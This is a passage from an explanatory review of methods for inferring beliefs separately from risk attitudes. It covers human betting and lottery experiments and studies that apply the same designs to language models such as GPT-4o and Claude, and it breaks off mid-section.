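The students first saw graphs of real stock prices from January to June of an unnamed year. For each graph, they reported the probability that the price at the end of December would fall in a marked range. They then reported probabilities for statements about a roll of two ten-sided dice, such as that the roll would be between 1 and 25. According to *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions of “A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians”*, by Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, each student gave 100 reports on stocks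 and 20 on dice, all with the same quadratic payment table.

One student reported 75 per cent both for a stock of the sugar company CSM and for a dice event with a true probability of 70 per cent, so the method puts the student's credence about the stock at 0.70. This assumes that whatever made the student report five points too high on the dice had the same effect on the report about the stock.

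In an example from Wakker and colleagues, someone with a credence of 0.75 and square-root utility reports 0.69 under the quadratic rule. If the person also weights probabilities as people commonly do in experiments, the report falls to 0.61. Recovering 0.75 by joint estimation would require the right functions for both effects, whereas matching requires only a dice event for which the person gives the same report.

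Nobody knew the students' true credences about the stocks, so the researchers tested whether the corrected numbers were coherent. They asked about two neighbouring price ranges and about the two combined. If credences are probabilities, those for the two separate ranges should add up to the one for the combined range. The correction reduced the errors. In the group where one randomly chosen report decided the payment, errors of around 0.40 fell from 95 to 65. But more than half of the overall discrepancy remained, which Wakker and colleagues attribute to the way people treat unknown odds. The correction can't remove this effect because it was fitted on dice, where the odds are known.

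### The case for each method

The argument for joint estimation is that it applies more widely than matching. The lotteries don't have to resemble the bets, and Andersen and colleagues point out that a researcher could even estimate risk attitudes from different people in the same population. Matching requires each person to do the same task twice with the same incentives, which is often impossible outside a laboratory. In the published version, they write that joint estimation works with virtually any well-specified model of choice. Researchers can also use the estimated utility function to predict how the same people would respond to a different bet, and the standard error of the credence includes the uncertainty about that function.

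Matching can also fail, or narrow a person's credence only to a range. In the earlier experiment by Sonnemans and Offerman, three of 21 people sometimes chose a lower report when the stated probability was higher, and the researchers had to leave them out. Another person chose the most extreme report, 100 per cent, when the stated probability was 90 per cent, the highest in the experiment. The same report from this person could therefore mean any credence from 90 to 100 per cent, and the researchers' rule was to use the midpoint, 95 per cent.

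Matching has the advantage of needing fewer assumptions. Being able to use any model of choice helps only if the researcher has a good way to pick one, and in the election experiment the choice of model moved two of the four credences by about 13 points. The lottery data can help the researcher pick a theory of risk, but they are much less informative about how noisy the bets are. Matching handles some of the noise without modelling it. If errors pull reports on dice and stocks equally far towards the middle, comparing the average reports cancels the effect. But the errors may well be smaller for dice, because that task is easier.

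The practical objections to matching are much weaker for a language model than for people, because an evaluator can collect thousands of reports on both kinds of event from the same model, with the same payment rule, and average out the scatter that made some of the students' data unusable. More data wouldn't help if the model simply copies a stated probability into its report. A change that Offerman and colleagues made in one version of their instructions might help. They replaced "probability judgment" with "number", so that students chose a number from the payment table without reading that it was a probability. An evaluator could also describe the odds only through the contents of an urn, although a capable model could easily work out the percentage.

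Both methods depend on the transfer assumption. Joint estimation requires the utility function and any probability weighting to carry over from the lotteries to the bets, while matching requires the whole relationship between probability and report to carry over. Matching uses one task rather than two, so fewer differences between the blocks could break the assumption. This makes it the safer starting point for an evaluator who mainly wants a model's credences. Joint estimation is more useful when the evaluator wants to know the risk attitude itself. An evaluator can also check one method against the other, since both should give the same credence if their assumptions hold.

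A third approach pays people in lottery tickets to make the correction unnecessary. The score sets their chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount of money they receive. Under expected utility, a 60 per cent chance of the prize is worth twice as much as a 30 per cent chance, however curved the utility function is, so an honest report is best for everyone. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout found evidence that this made people behave as if their utility were linear under the quadratic rule. Sonnemans and Offerman were more doubtful, citing a 1999 experiment in which paying in tickets failed to make people risk neutral.

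By 2020, a version of this design called the binarized scoring rule had become the standard method. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) tested it on events with known probabilities and found that people reported less truthfully when they had clear information about the incentives. A payment rule that makes honesty optimal in theory doesn't guarantee honest reports, so an evaluator who explains such a rule to a language model should also test it on known odds.

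## Bets with nine bookmakers on balls in a cage

Bets on the balls in a bingo cage allow a firmer test of the method than bets on an election, because the researchers know the true share of orange balls. In *Inferring beliefs as subjectively imprecise probabilities*, Andersen and colleagues ran the bookmaker task using such cages with 97 students at the University of Central Florida, in the same month as the election experiment.

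### The cages and the bookmakers

Each cage stood on a tall table and held 60 balls, some orange and the rest white. An assistant took a towel off the cage, turned the cage for about ten seconds and covered it again. The students then bet on the colour of a ball to be drawn from it. Each session used three cages, with a low, a medium and a high number of orange balls. The numbers used across all the sessions were 6, 12, 30, 33, 45 and 48. The students also made 45 lottery choices, as in the election experiment.

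For every cage, students had to place a separate bet with each of nine bookmakers. The house probabilities for orange rose in steps of 0.1, from 0.1 at the first bookmaker to 0.9 at the last. At most one of a student's bets, chosen at random, paid out, so students had no reason to hedge one bet with another.

A single bet puts only one limit on a credence. If a risk-neutral student bets on orange at a house probability of 0.3, the student's credence in orange is at least 0.3, but it could be 0.31 or 0.95. Betting with a row of bookmakers gives the other limit. If the same student switches to white at 0.4, the credence is between 0.3 and 0.4.

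Risk aversion changes the limits on a student's credence. The researchers estimated r at 0.48, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.44 to 0.52. At r = 0.48, the bookmaker formula converts the nine house probabilities to credences of 0.24, 0.33, 0.39, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.61, 0.67 and 0.76. A student who switches between house probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 therefore has a credence between 0.39 and 0.45.

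The row therefore measures middling credences more finely than it seems to, but it can't distinguish among very low credences or among very high ones. A student with any credence below 0.24 should bet on white with all nine bookmakers. Andersen and colleagues had described this problem in their 2009 working paper, where 25 students bet on events such as Donald Rumsfeld's resignation as US defense secretary. One student bet on the resignation with every bookmaker, and the researchers calculated that any credence from 0.73 to 1 would produce those bets for someone with r = 0.57.

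Three of the six cages had true shares outside the range from 0.24 to 0.76. To distinguish a credence of 0.10 from a lower one at r = 0.48, the researchers would have needed a bookmaker who paid about $69 for every dollar bet on orange.

### The estimates and the true shares

The first fit gives all the students the same credence for each cage and uses the same kind of joint likelihood as the election study. The last column of the table shows roughly what a researcher who assumed risk neutrality would infer from the same switching points. This calculation uses the simple bookmaker formula, without noise or the second curvature parameter.

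| Orange balls | True share | Estimated credence | 95 per cent interval | Same switch read with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.34–0.40 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.61 |
| 33 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.59 |
| 45 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62–0.80 | 0.85 |
| 48 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.86 |

For the four cages with at least 30 orange balls, the estimates are within about eight percentage points of the true share, although only two of the four intervals contain it. The estimates are much worse for the two cages with fewer orange balls: almost zero when the true share is 0.10, and nearly 0.40 when it is 0.20.

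Correcting for risk aversion brings the estimate closer to the truth for the cages with 30, 33 and 45 orange balls, but moves it further away for those with 12 and 48. The average error is between seven and eight points with or without the correction. These six cages are therefore weak evidence that the correction improves accuracy.

A later experiment, with one of the same researchers, produced a less favourable result. Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Bayesian Beliefs*, recruited 111 students at Durham University to bet on which of two boxes of dice an experimenter had chosen at random. Each die in the white box had six white sides and four blue ones, and each die in the blue box had four white sides and six blue ones. In each session, one student rolled the dice from the chosen box and announced the result, and the others bet with 19 bookmakers. If four of five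 dice came up white, Bayes's rule gave the white box a probability of 0.77.

When Antoniou and colleagues assumed risk neutrality, the credence they inferred was exactly right for a true probability of 0.60 and moderately close for 0.77 and 0.88. When they used the fitted r of about 0.5, all three estimates were too low. The bookmaker formula explains why the estimates fell. If students had switched exactly at the three true probabilities, correcting for risk aversion would have lowered the inferred credences to 0.55, 0.65 and 0.73. Adding probability weighting didn't fix the estimates either, because the weighting function fitted to the students' choices had the wrong shape.

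This doesn't show that the students were risk neutral when they bet, since they may have applied Bayes's rule badly. They could have underestimated the strong evidence while their risk aversion made their switching points more extreme, and the two effects could have roughly cancelled. Betting on the cages doesn't require Bayes's rule, but it leaves a similar ambiguity.

### False beliefs or the wrong model of choice

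The near-zero estimate for the cage with six orange balls is weak evidence of what the students believed. With r = 0.48, a student who correctly put the share at 0.10 should never bet on orange, and neither should a student who saw no orange balls, so only the noise in the model distinguishes the two. If the noise was as low as in the lotteries of the election experiment, then for a $1 stake a student with a credence of 0.10 would mistakenly bet on orange with the first bookmaker about one time in 20, and a student with a credence of 0.001 would do so less than one time in 100. The estimate therefore depends on how often students made an unattractive bet, and on whether the model describes such mistakes correctly.

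The cage with 12 orange balls is harder to explain away. A student with a credence of 0.20 should also bet on white with every bookmaker, but the estimate of 0.37 implies a switch between the second and third. Either the students overestimated the number of orange balls or the fitted model misdescribes how they bet. In the simple formula, all of these pairs produce the same switching point:

- a credence of 0.37 with r = 0.48
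- a credence of 0.26 with r = 0
- a credence of 0.20 with r = −0.34, which means the students liked risk.

The lottery choices support the first pair only if the students had the same risk attitude when they placed their bets. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in their conclusion. The estimates for men and women also show how much the inference depends on the utility function. For this cage, the estimated credence was about 0.42 for women and 0.37 for men, and women had a significantly higher r. Because of that difference in r, the method could have given men and women different credences even if they had placed identical bets.

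Curvature has no effect at a house probability of 0.5, so it can't explain why the estimate was 0.56 for the cage with equal numbers of each colour. The students may have overestimated the share of orange balls, or they may have liked betting on orange. The instructions described a bet on white as a bet "against" orange, which could have made orange the more natural choice.

The cages with 12 and 48 orange balls are the same display with the colours swapped. But the students' estimated credence in the rarer colour was 0.37 when it was orange and 0.28 when it was white. A model of risk that treats the colours alike can't produce this difference, so at least part of the error probably came from how students saw the balls or felt about the colours.

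The researchers can't tell how large that part was, because they have no separate measure of what the students saw. They could have asked each student how many balls were orange. They could also have run the same paid bets on a cage after announcing its contents. That would have fixed the students' beliefs, so any remaining error would have come from the model of choice. The students did practise on a cage whose contents they knew, but only to learn the task.

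### A credence with a spread

The first fit assumes that everyone left with the same credence after a ten-second look at moving balls. In the second, Andersen and colleagues estimate a distribution of credences for each cage. They start with a normally distributed number x, with mean m and standard deviation s, and convert it to a probability:

π = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

This keeps every credence between 0 and 1. The computer now searches for m and s instead of a single π. For each trial pair, it draws 100 credences from the distribution. It takes one student's bets and calculates how probable the whole row would be at each of the 100 credences, then averages the results. Adding the logarithms of these averages over all students gives the simulated log likelihood:

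log L = Σ log[(1/100) × Σ Π P(bet | π)].

The product (Π) is over one student's bets, the inner sum is over the 100 draws, and the outer sum is over students. The researchers treat r and α the same way, so students can also differ in their risk attitudes.

One draw of π has to account for a student's whole row of bets, so the method can separate spread from noise. A noisy student places conflicting bets, such as white at a house probability of 0.2 but orange at 0.3. A student with a higher credence bets consistently but switches later in the row.

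Allowing for a spread changes the results considerably. For the cages with 45 and 48 orange balls, the estimated distributions are almost the same as those the researchers got by fixing the means at the true shares, so the shortfalls in the table largely disappear. For the cage with six, the mean moves from almost zero to significantly above 0.10, so the same bets give an estimate that is significantly too low without a spread and significantly too high with one. The overestimate for 12 orange balls remains, which makes it the most robust error in the experiment.

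The estimated spread can also be misleading. For the cage with 30 orange balls, the standard deviation is only 0.003 around a mean of 0.54, but students' credences could have differed by several percentage points. At r = 0.48, any credence between 0.50 and 0.55 leads to the same nine bets.

Andersen and colleagues offer two interpretations of the spread, which they treat as equivalent ways to read the same estimates. In the first, each student bets as if certain of one figure, but the figure differs between students, so one thinks 15 per cent of the balls are orange and another thinks 20 per cent. In the second, each student is unsure of the figure, and the whole distribution describes that student's beliefs.

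Expected utility makes the second interpretation difficult to test. Suppose a student thinks the chance of orange is equally likely to be 0.60 or 0.70. The expected utility of a bet on orange is

½ × [0.60 × u(win) + 0.40 × u(lose)] + ½ × [0.70 × u(win) + 0.30 × u(lose)],

which equals 0.65 × u(win) + 0.35 × u(lose). A student who is sure that the chance is 0.65 values the bet in exactly the same way. The argument works for any distribution with the same mean, provided the student treats a chance of a chance as a single overall chance. One person's bets can therefore reveal the mean of that person's distribution but nothing about its width.

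This also counts against the second interpretation of the fitted spread. If every student had the same distribution and maximized expected utility, they would all bet according to its mean, and their credences would show no spread. The second interpretation works only if each student bets using a single value drawn from their private distribution, or if students don't maximize expected utility, whereas the first requires neither assumption.

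### When the subjects are samples from one model

A researcher could give the same battery to a language model 97 times and fit the same distribution. The spread could mean that separate runs of the model reach different credences, as different people might. It could also mean that a single run, like an unsure person, has no settled credence, in which case the researcher could still infer only its mean credence from its bets.

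The probability a model gives for a case can vary with the reasoning it produces on a particular run. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about cases such as whether a patient had kidney disease. For each case, they sampled several passages of reasoning and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case was between passages, and the rest was between answers that followed the same passage. A credence inferred from one set of answers generally predicted other answers better when both followed the same passage.

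This is a reason to treat a passage of reasoning, rather than a single answer, as the counterpart of a student. The simulated likelihood can separate spread from noise only if the researcher specifies which bets share a credence. If each of the nine bets comes from a fresh run, each may reflect a different credence, and the spread between runs looks much like noise. But if all nine come from one conversation, the model can read its earlier bets and stay consistent with them. Smolin and Wilder's branching method avoids both problems because the model answers each question after the same reasoning, without seeing its other answers.

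Lin (2025) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a model's repeated responses are neither one participant's repeated answers nor the answers of many individuals. Treating them as independent participants inflates the sample size and makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Lin's companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), recommends generalizing from independent test items when a study has only a few models. For the bookmaker battery, that means using many different cages instead of running one cage thousands of times.

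Smolin and Wilder also offered models bets at four different odds, alongside instructions that should lead a risk-neutral agent to the same decisions. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept the bet than to follow the equivalent instruction. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the effect, but they had no lottery block to measure risk aversion separately.

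An informal test comes closer to the bingo cages because its probability is known. In the undated blog post *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, kosti offered models two bets on a fair 1,024-sided die. One paid $50 if the die landed on a prime number, and the other paid a varying amount if it didn't. If a model maximizes its average winnings and switches to the second bet when it pays $y, its credence in a prime is y/(50 + y). The true probability is 172/1,024, or about 0.17, so the model should switch at about $10.

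The models had to answer without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always chose the non-prime bet until the implied credence had fallen to about 0.0001, which corresponds to a payout of half a cent. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 erred in the other direction. But when kosti asked directly for the probability, again without reasoning, all the models gave estimates close to the truth. The cage experiment had no such separate measure of credence. These estimates suggest that the credences implied by the bets were wrong because of how the models chose, rather than what they believed about primes. Sonnet 4 may have picked the more likely event and ignored the payoffs.

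The follow-up by kosti, *Adding Facts and Watching LLMs Snap to Rationality*, put the expected value of each bet in the prompt, and almost all the models then switched at the correct payout. These posts deserve little weight because the author gives no full name, the follow-up used three runs per model, and the models are now outdated. The prompt also told the models to maximize expected winnings, so the test measured how well they followed that instruction rather than their own attitude to risk. When the models could reason before answering, they all switched at the correct payout.

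## Insurance claims and urns: fitting beliefs and utilities to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Helzner has come closest so far to applying the two-block design to language models. Helzner worked out what can be learned from each block, tested the method on simulated agents, and then fitted part of it to choices that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about insurance claims and urns. Both models are several generations old.

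No published study appears to have run the full battery of lotteries and bets on a newer model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together, but from choices in multi-round games. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but its 28 pairs of gambles correspond only to the lottery part of the battery.

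### The choice model

In Helzner's choice model, each option can lead to one of several outcomes, ranked from worst (utility 0) to best (utility 1). The parameter δ is the set of utility steps between neighbouring outcomes, and these steps add up to 1.

With three outcomes, the only unknown utility is that of the middle one, v. If the outcomes were $0, $50 and $100, v would be 0.5 for a risk-neutral agent and about 0.71 for an agent with r = 0.5. δ therefore plays the same role as r in the earlier experiments, but it doesn't require a power function and also works for outcomes that aren't money.

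The parameter β describes beliefs. Each option has a list of numerical features, and β contains a weight for each combination of feature and outcome. Adding up the weighted features gives every outcome a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into credences that sum to 1. These credences and the utilities determine the option's expected utility.

The last parameter, α, is the agent's sensitivity to differences in expected utility. It is unrelated to the α in the expo-power function. Choices follow the same logit rule as in the election experiment, so the log odds of choosing one option over another are α times the difference in their expected utilities. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random. Sensitivity is the inverse of that experiment's noise parameter, so the students' noise of 0.07 corresponds to an α of about 14.

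### Why bets alone leave beliefs and utilities entangled

Suppose an agent chooses between two options without stated probabilities. It thinks option A will lead to the middle outcome with probability π and otherwise to the worst. It thinks option B has a 0.3 chance of the best outcome and otherwise leads to the worst. The log odds of choosing A are

α × (πv − 0.3).

If α = 20, π = 0.8 and v = 0.5, the log odds are 2, and the agent chooses A about 88 per cent of the time. Setting π = 0.5 and v = 0.8 gives the same result, so the agent could be either fairly sure of an outcome it values moderately or unsure of an outcome it values highly.

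A larger set of options adds some information, because the same β and δ must fit every choice. But in Helzner's simulations, the ranges for both beliefs and utilities stayed wide, while the fits recovered α well.

### What stated probabilities add in principle

The same agent now chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a lottery with a stated 65 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 35 per cent chance of the worst. The log odds of choosing the certain outcome are α × (v − 0.65), which doesn't contain β. With α = 20, an agent with v = 0.5 chooses the certain outcome about 5 per cent of the time, and an agent with v = 0.8 does so about 95 per cent of the time.

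This calculation takes α as known, but we can estimate it from another lottery choice. If the agent chooses between an 80 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, the log odds of choosing the 80 per cent lottery are 0.2α, whatever the value of v.

Helzner proves a general version of this argument. With K outcomes, a researcher needs at least K lotteries whose probabilities differ in enough directions. The choices also have to link the lotteries, so that the researcher can compare any two through a chain of shared options. Unlimited data from such a lottery block would determine both α and δ.

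Knowing α and δ may not be enough to recover credences. Suppose the researcher knows that v = 0.5 and that an option has an expected utility of 0.4. The agent could think the middle outcome has a probability of 0.8 and the worst 0.2, or that the best has a probability of 0.4 and the worst 0.6. The researcher can distinguish between these beliefs only through comparisons with other options governed by the same β.

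Whether those comparisons are enough depends on the design. Helzner's small simulated design had 15 options with five features each, which gave 10 free belief weights and up to 14 independent differences in expected utility. A numerical check showed that these differences could determine the weights, at least locally. The experiments with real language models had 64 or 96 free weights, but their 30 options provide at most 29 differences, so no number of choices among those options could identify β. The election and bingo-cage experiments avoided this problem because each bet depended on a single event, with only one credence to estimate.

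### What the lotteries added in simulation

A researcher with 50 choices needs to know how precise the estimates will be, which identification doesn't settle because it concerns what unlimited data would reveal. Helzner tested this precision on 100 simulated agents with known parameters. For each agent, Helzner used a Bayesian fit, starting with a prior (a distribution of plausible parameter values) and updating it using the agent's choices.

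For each agent, Helzner compared two fits, each to 50 choices. One used only choices without stated probabilities, and the other replaced 25 of these with lottery choices. Including the lotteries narrowed the 90 per cent interval for the utilities by only 0.8 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. The gain was therefore real but too small to be useful in practice. The average error in the utility estimates hardly changed.

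The lotteries didn't detectably improve the estimate of α either. The error was 8 per cent larger with them, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 per cent smaller to 22 per cent larger. Doubling the number of bets from 25 to 50 reduced the error by 27 per cent.

### How far the result depends on the design

Most of the simulated agents were very noisy. The prior for α had a median of 1, and *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, the first report in Helzner's supporting series, acknowledges that choices are nearly random at that value. The 0.8 per cent figure is a median across agents, so it mainly describes the noisy ones.

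The lotteries were also fairly similar to one another. We calculate from Helzner's figures that they typically differed from a reference lottery by about 20 percentage points in the probability of any one outcome. If an agent with α = 1 chose repeatedly between two lotteries that far apart, moving v all the way from 0 to 1 would change the share of choices going to one of them by about five points. With 25 choices, the 95 per cent margin of error on that share is about 20 points.

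Helzner suggests a better lottery for measuring utilities, in which the agent chooses between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The next table shows how often agents would take the certain outcome. Its last row uses an estimate for GPT-4o's lottery choices from the risky-alternatives report in the same series, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*.

| Sensitivity | Takes the middle outcome if v = 0.3 | Takes the middle outcome if v = 0.7 |
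|---|---|---|
| α = 1, median of the simulation's prior | 45% | 55% |
| α = 14, students in the election experiment | 6% | 94% |
| α = 41, GPT-4o with the least random sampling | under 1% | over 99% |

Reliably telling the two utilities apart would take nearly 400 choices at α = 1, even with this well-chosen lottery, but only a few at α = 14. Helzner notes more generally that better lotteries help less when sensitivity is low.

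When sensitivity is very high, as at α = 41, the answer to this one question shows little more than whether v is above or below 0.5. The researcher then has to vary the stated probability in small steps to find where the agent switches.

Another of Helzner's simulations supports the view that the tiny gain reflects a small and noisy battery. The Claude insurance report, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), describes 20 simulated agents with a prior median of about 20 for α. Each made 300 choices without lotteries. The average 90 per cent interval for a utility step was 0.33 wide, compared with 0.90 under the prior alone, so bets alone narrowed the utility estimates considerably.

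This simulation differed from the 100-agent comparison in both sensitivity and number of choices, so it can't show which difference mattered more or how much lotteries would have helped. Estimates from the real data are probably less precise than those from the simulation, because the options in the real claims had more similar expected utilities than those in the simulated claims, whose features were randomly generated.

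The human experiments had much larger lottery blocks. The students in the bingo-cage study made 4,365 lottery choices in total, while Helzner's comparison used 25. If r fully describes utility, the students' interval for r, 0.44 to 0.52, puts the utility of $50 between 0.68 and 0.72 on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1.

That precision also depended on assumptions. In their main fit, Andersen and colleagues assumed that the students shared a utility function. When such a function has few parameters, choices about one prize help estimate the utilities of all the others. Helzner estimated each agent separately and restricted only the order of the utilities.

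The human results and Helzner's simulation are therefore compatible. A lottery block can measure curvature well if it is large, its lotteries differ enough and the agent isn't too noisy. An evaluator can meet the first two conditions with a language model, since it is easy to collect thousands of choices.

### Checking a design on simulated agents

Helzner's simulations are an example of parameter recovery. A researcher picks parameter values, simulates the choices an agent with those values would make, fits the choice model to those choices and compares the estimates with the true values. In the small design without lotteries, the 90 per cent intervals for α contained the true value in 45 of 50 runs, the intended rate. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were much less informative.

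Results at the scale of the real experiments were less reassuring. Helzner's stated standard was an average bias in α of at most about 10 per cent and a typical error well below 25 per cent. The Claude insurance report gives a bias of 26 per cent and a typical error of 52 per cent, although the intervals still contained the true value 90 per cent of the time. With only 20 runs, a few agents with high sensitivity could account for much of the bias and error, but the results are still a reason to distrust the absolute level of α in that experiment.

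A related test, simulation-based calibration, checks whether a fitting method's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The researcher draws true parameters from the prior, simulates choices and fits them, then records where each true value ranks among the values sampled from the fitted distribution. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. If the true values rank near the extremes too often, the method's intervals are too narrow. Helzner ran 999 repetitions, and α, β and δ all passed.

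A method can pass this test even when the data are uninformative. Suppose the prior for v is uniform between 0 and 1, and the choices carry no information about v. The correct 90 per cent interval is then always 0.05 to 0.95, which contains the true value in 90 per cent of simulations, so the method passes.

The standard check also examines one parameter at a time, so it can't show that overestimated credences tend to come with underestimated utilities. A version that checked β and δ together could detect whether the method misstated their joint uncertainty. But as Helzner points out, a method would pass even that check if it correctly reported that the two were entangled. To detect the entanglement, a researcher has to compare the fitted ranges with the prior and examine how the errors in β and δ are correlated.

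These checks are most useful before collecting any data. A designer can simulate the planned lotteries and bets at several levels of noise and see how wide the intervals for the credences will be. Each of Helzner's fits takes between a few seconds and a few minutes on one processor core, so trying many designs takes little computing time.

Ordinary parameter recovery can't test the transfer assumption because its simulated agents have the same utilities in both blocks. A designer could instead simulate agents whose utilities differ between blocks, fit the usual shared-utility model, and measure the error in the inferred credences.

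### Four experiments with language models

Helzner studied how sampling temperature affects α, using two language models and two tasks. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each piece of text. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the most likely next piece.

The insurance prompt described the language model as a claims analyst choosing which claim to forward for investigation. There were 30 claims and three possible outcomes: neither, one or both of two investigators would agree that the claim deserved investigation. According to the prompt-variation report, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, this prompt listed the outcomes but did not instruct the model to maximize expected utility. A separate variant added that instruction.

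In the urn task, the options were 30 gambles that paid $0, $1, $2 or $3 depending on the colour of a ball. Helzner (2026), in *From Insurance to Urns*, gives examples:

- Eight gambles stated every ball count. One urn had 40 red, 30 blue, 20 green and 10 white balls, which paid $3, $1, $2 and $0.
- Twelve gave only limits for some colours, such as at least 15 black and at least 15 yellow.
- Ten gave the count for only one colour, such as 30 red balls among 90, with an unknown mixture of black and yellow for the rest.

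In both tasks, the language model first wrote a short assessment of each claim or gamble. An embedding model converted each assessment into a list of numbers, which Helzner reduced to 32 features. The language model then faced 100 choice problems with two to four options each. It saw each problem in three different orders, which gave about 300 choices at each temperature. With five temperatures in each of the four experiments, the total was about 6,000 choices.

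The temperatures were 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 for GPT-4o, and 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 for Claude, because Anthropic's interface doesn't allow values above 1. It is unclear which Claude model took part, because Helzner's paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the configuration printed in the Claude insurance report lists a version of Claude Sonnet 4 dated May 2025.

None of the four fits included a lottery block. Helzner used the bets-only version of the choice model, with a new prior for α in each task. Even the eight urn gambles with complete ball counts entered the fit only as features of the written assessments, so the choice model treated their probabilities as unknown. The fits therefore couldn't separate the language models' credences from their utilities, and Helzner draws conclusions only about α.

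The table shows the estimated change in α for each one-unit increase in temperature.

| Experiment | Change in α | 90 per cent interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

Both GPT-4o experiments showed an effect, but neither Claude experiment did. In the urn task, GPT-4o's estimated α fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5 (GPT-4o urn report, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, 2026). With that drop, GPT-4o would choose the better of two gambles whose expected utilities differ by 0.02 about 74 per cent of the time, down from 90. Helzner repeated the fits with three other priors for α, and the pattern across the four experiments stayed the same.

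The results don't establish that the two language models respond differently to temperature. The Claude insurance experiment could reliably detect only a fall in α of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's in the same task. The probability that α fell faster for GPT-4o than for Claude in that task was only 0.82. Temperature affected both the written assessments and the final choices, so either stage could have caused the fall in GPT-4o's α.

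It is also unclear how much α reveals about expected utility in these experiments. With 32 features and only 30 options, the belief weights can assign almost any credences to each option, although the prior discourages extreme weights. The fit can therefore come close to giving every claim its own value. A high α mainly shows that the language model ranks the claims consistently. A language model that always forwarded the claim with the longest description could also get a high α. For a similar reason, the urn fits can't distinguish a dislike of unknown odds from pessimistic beliefs about the balls.

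### Adding stated probabilities for GPT-4o

The risky-alternatives report did fit both blocks to real choices. It added 30 lotteries over the three insurance outcomes, such as one with stated probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent. GPT-4o made 300 lottery choices at each of the five temperatures, and only one response was unusable. For each temperature, the report combined these with the 300 earlier choices about claims.

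A fit with the same α in both blocks described the lottery choices poorly, because GPT-4o's choices were noisier than the shared α implied. In 71 to 96 per cent of simulated data sets, depending on the temperature, agents picked the lottery that the choice model ranked highest at least as often as GPT-4o had.

When each block had its own sensitivity, the estimates at a temperature of 0 were about 70 for the insurance claims and 41 for the lotteries. Another version estimated the ratio of lottery sensitivity to claim sensitivity directly. The median estimate of this ratio was between 0.71 and 0.94 at every temperature, although some of the 90 per cent intervals included 1.

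GPT-4o's choices look noisier among lotteries than among insurance claims, even though stated probabilities might be expected to make choices easier. GPT-4o may handle numbers less reliably than descriptions. The flexible belief weights could also produce the gap by themselves, because they can adjust to fit odd choices among claims, whereas the lottery probabilities are fixed, so odd choices among lotteries have to count as noise. The report gives both explanations but no data to decide between them.

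This matters for joint estimation because an assumption about noise can change the inferred credence considerably, as it probably did in the election experiment. A researcher should at least allow the two blocks to have different amounts of noise.

The report doesn't test whether GPT-4o's risk attitude carries over from the lotteries to the bets, since all three versions of its choice model use the same utilities in both blocks. Just allowing different utilities wouldn't be a good test, because the researcher would then have to estimate the betting block's utilities from bets alone, without the lotteries that were supposed to separate utilities from credences.

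A better test would use bets for which the researcher knows the right probabilities. The eight urn gambles with complete ball counts come close, because a capable language model can work out the odds from the description. A researcher could estimate the utilities of $1 and $2 from those gambles, estimate them again from lotteries with stated percentages, and see whether the two sets of estimates agree.

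## Clinical diagnosis: using stated probabilities to fit a model's costs

A researcher can also separate credences from utilities in the opposite order, by first asking a model for its probability and then working out which utilities would explain its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this for four diagnostic tasks in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026). In February 2026, Yamin and colleagues had used the same tasks to test whether a model's stated probability can stand in for its credence.

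In each task, the model read a short description of a patient and judged whether the patient had a particular condition. The data for structural heart disease came from electrocardiogram records at Columbia University Medical Center, and the data for diabetes came from a US health survey. The fever and infant colic tasks used probability models built by a paediatric specialist. The researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models have since surpassed all of these.

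The researchers asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked whether it could make a decision about the patient, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it could not make a decision, they counted that as a deferral. Otherwise, they used its answer to the second question, which was either to diagnose the condition or to rule it out.

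### From decisions to costs

The May study assigns a cost to each way a decision can turn out badly: c_FP for diagnosing a healthy patient (a false positive), c_FN for missing a sick one (a false negative) and c_D for deferring. A correct decision costs nothing. At a probability p, the expected costs are

- (1 − p) × c_FP for diagnosing the condition
- p × c_FN for ruling it out
- c_D for deferring.

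If the three costs are 1, 4 and 0.5, expected cost is lowest when the model rules the condition out for p below 0.125, defers for p between 0.125 and 0.5, and diagnoses for p above 0.5. Deferring has the same role as the sure payment in a bet, since its cost doesn't depend on whether the patient has the condition.

The researchers used the same logit rule as in the election experiment, but with L_a, the expected cost of action a, in place of expected utility:

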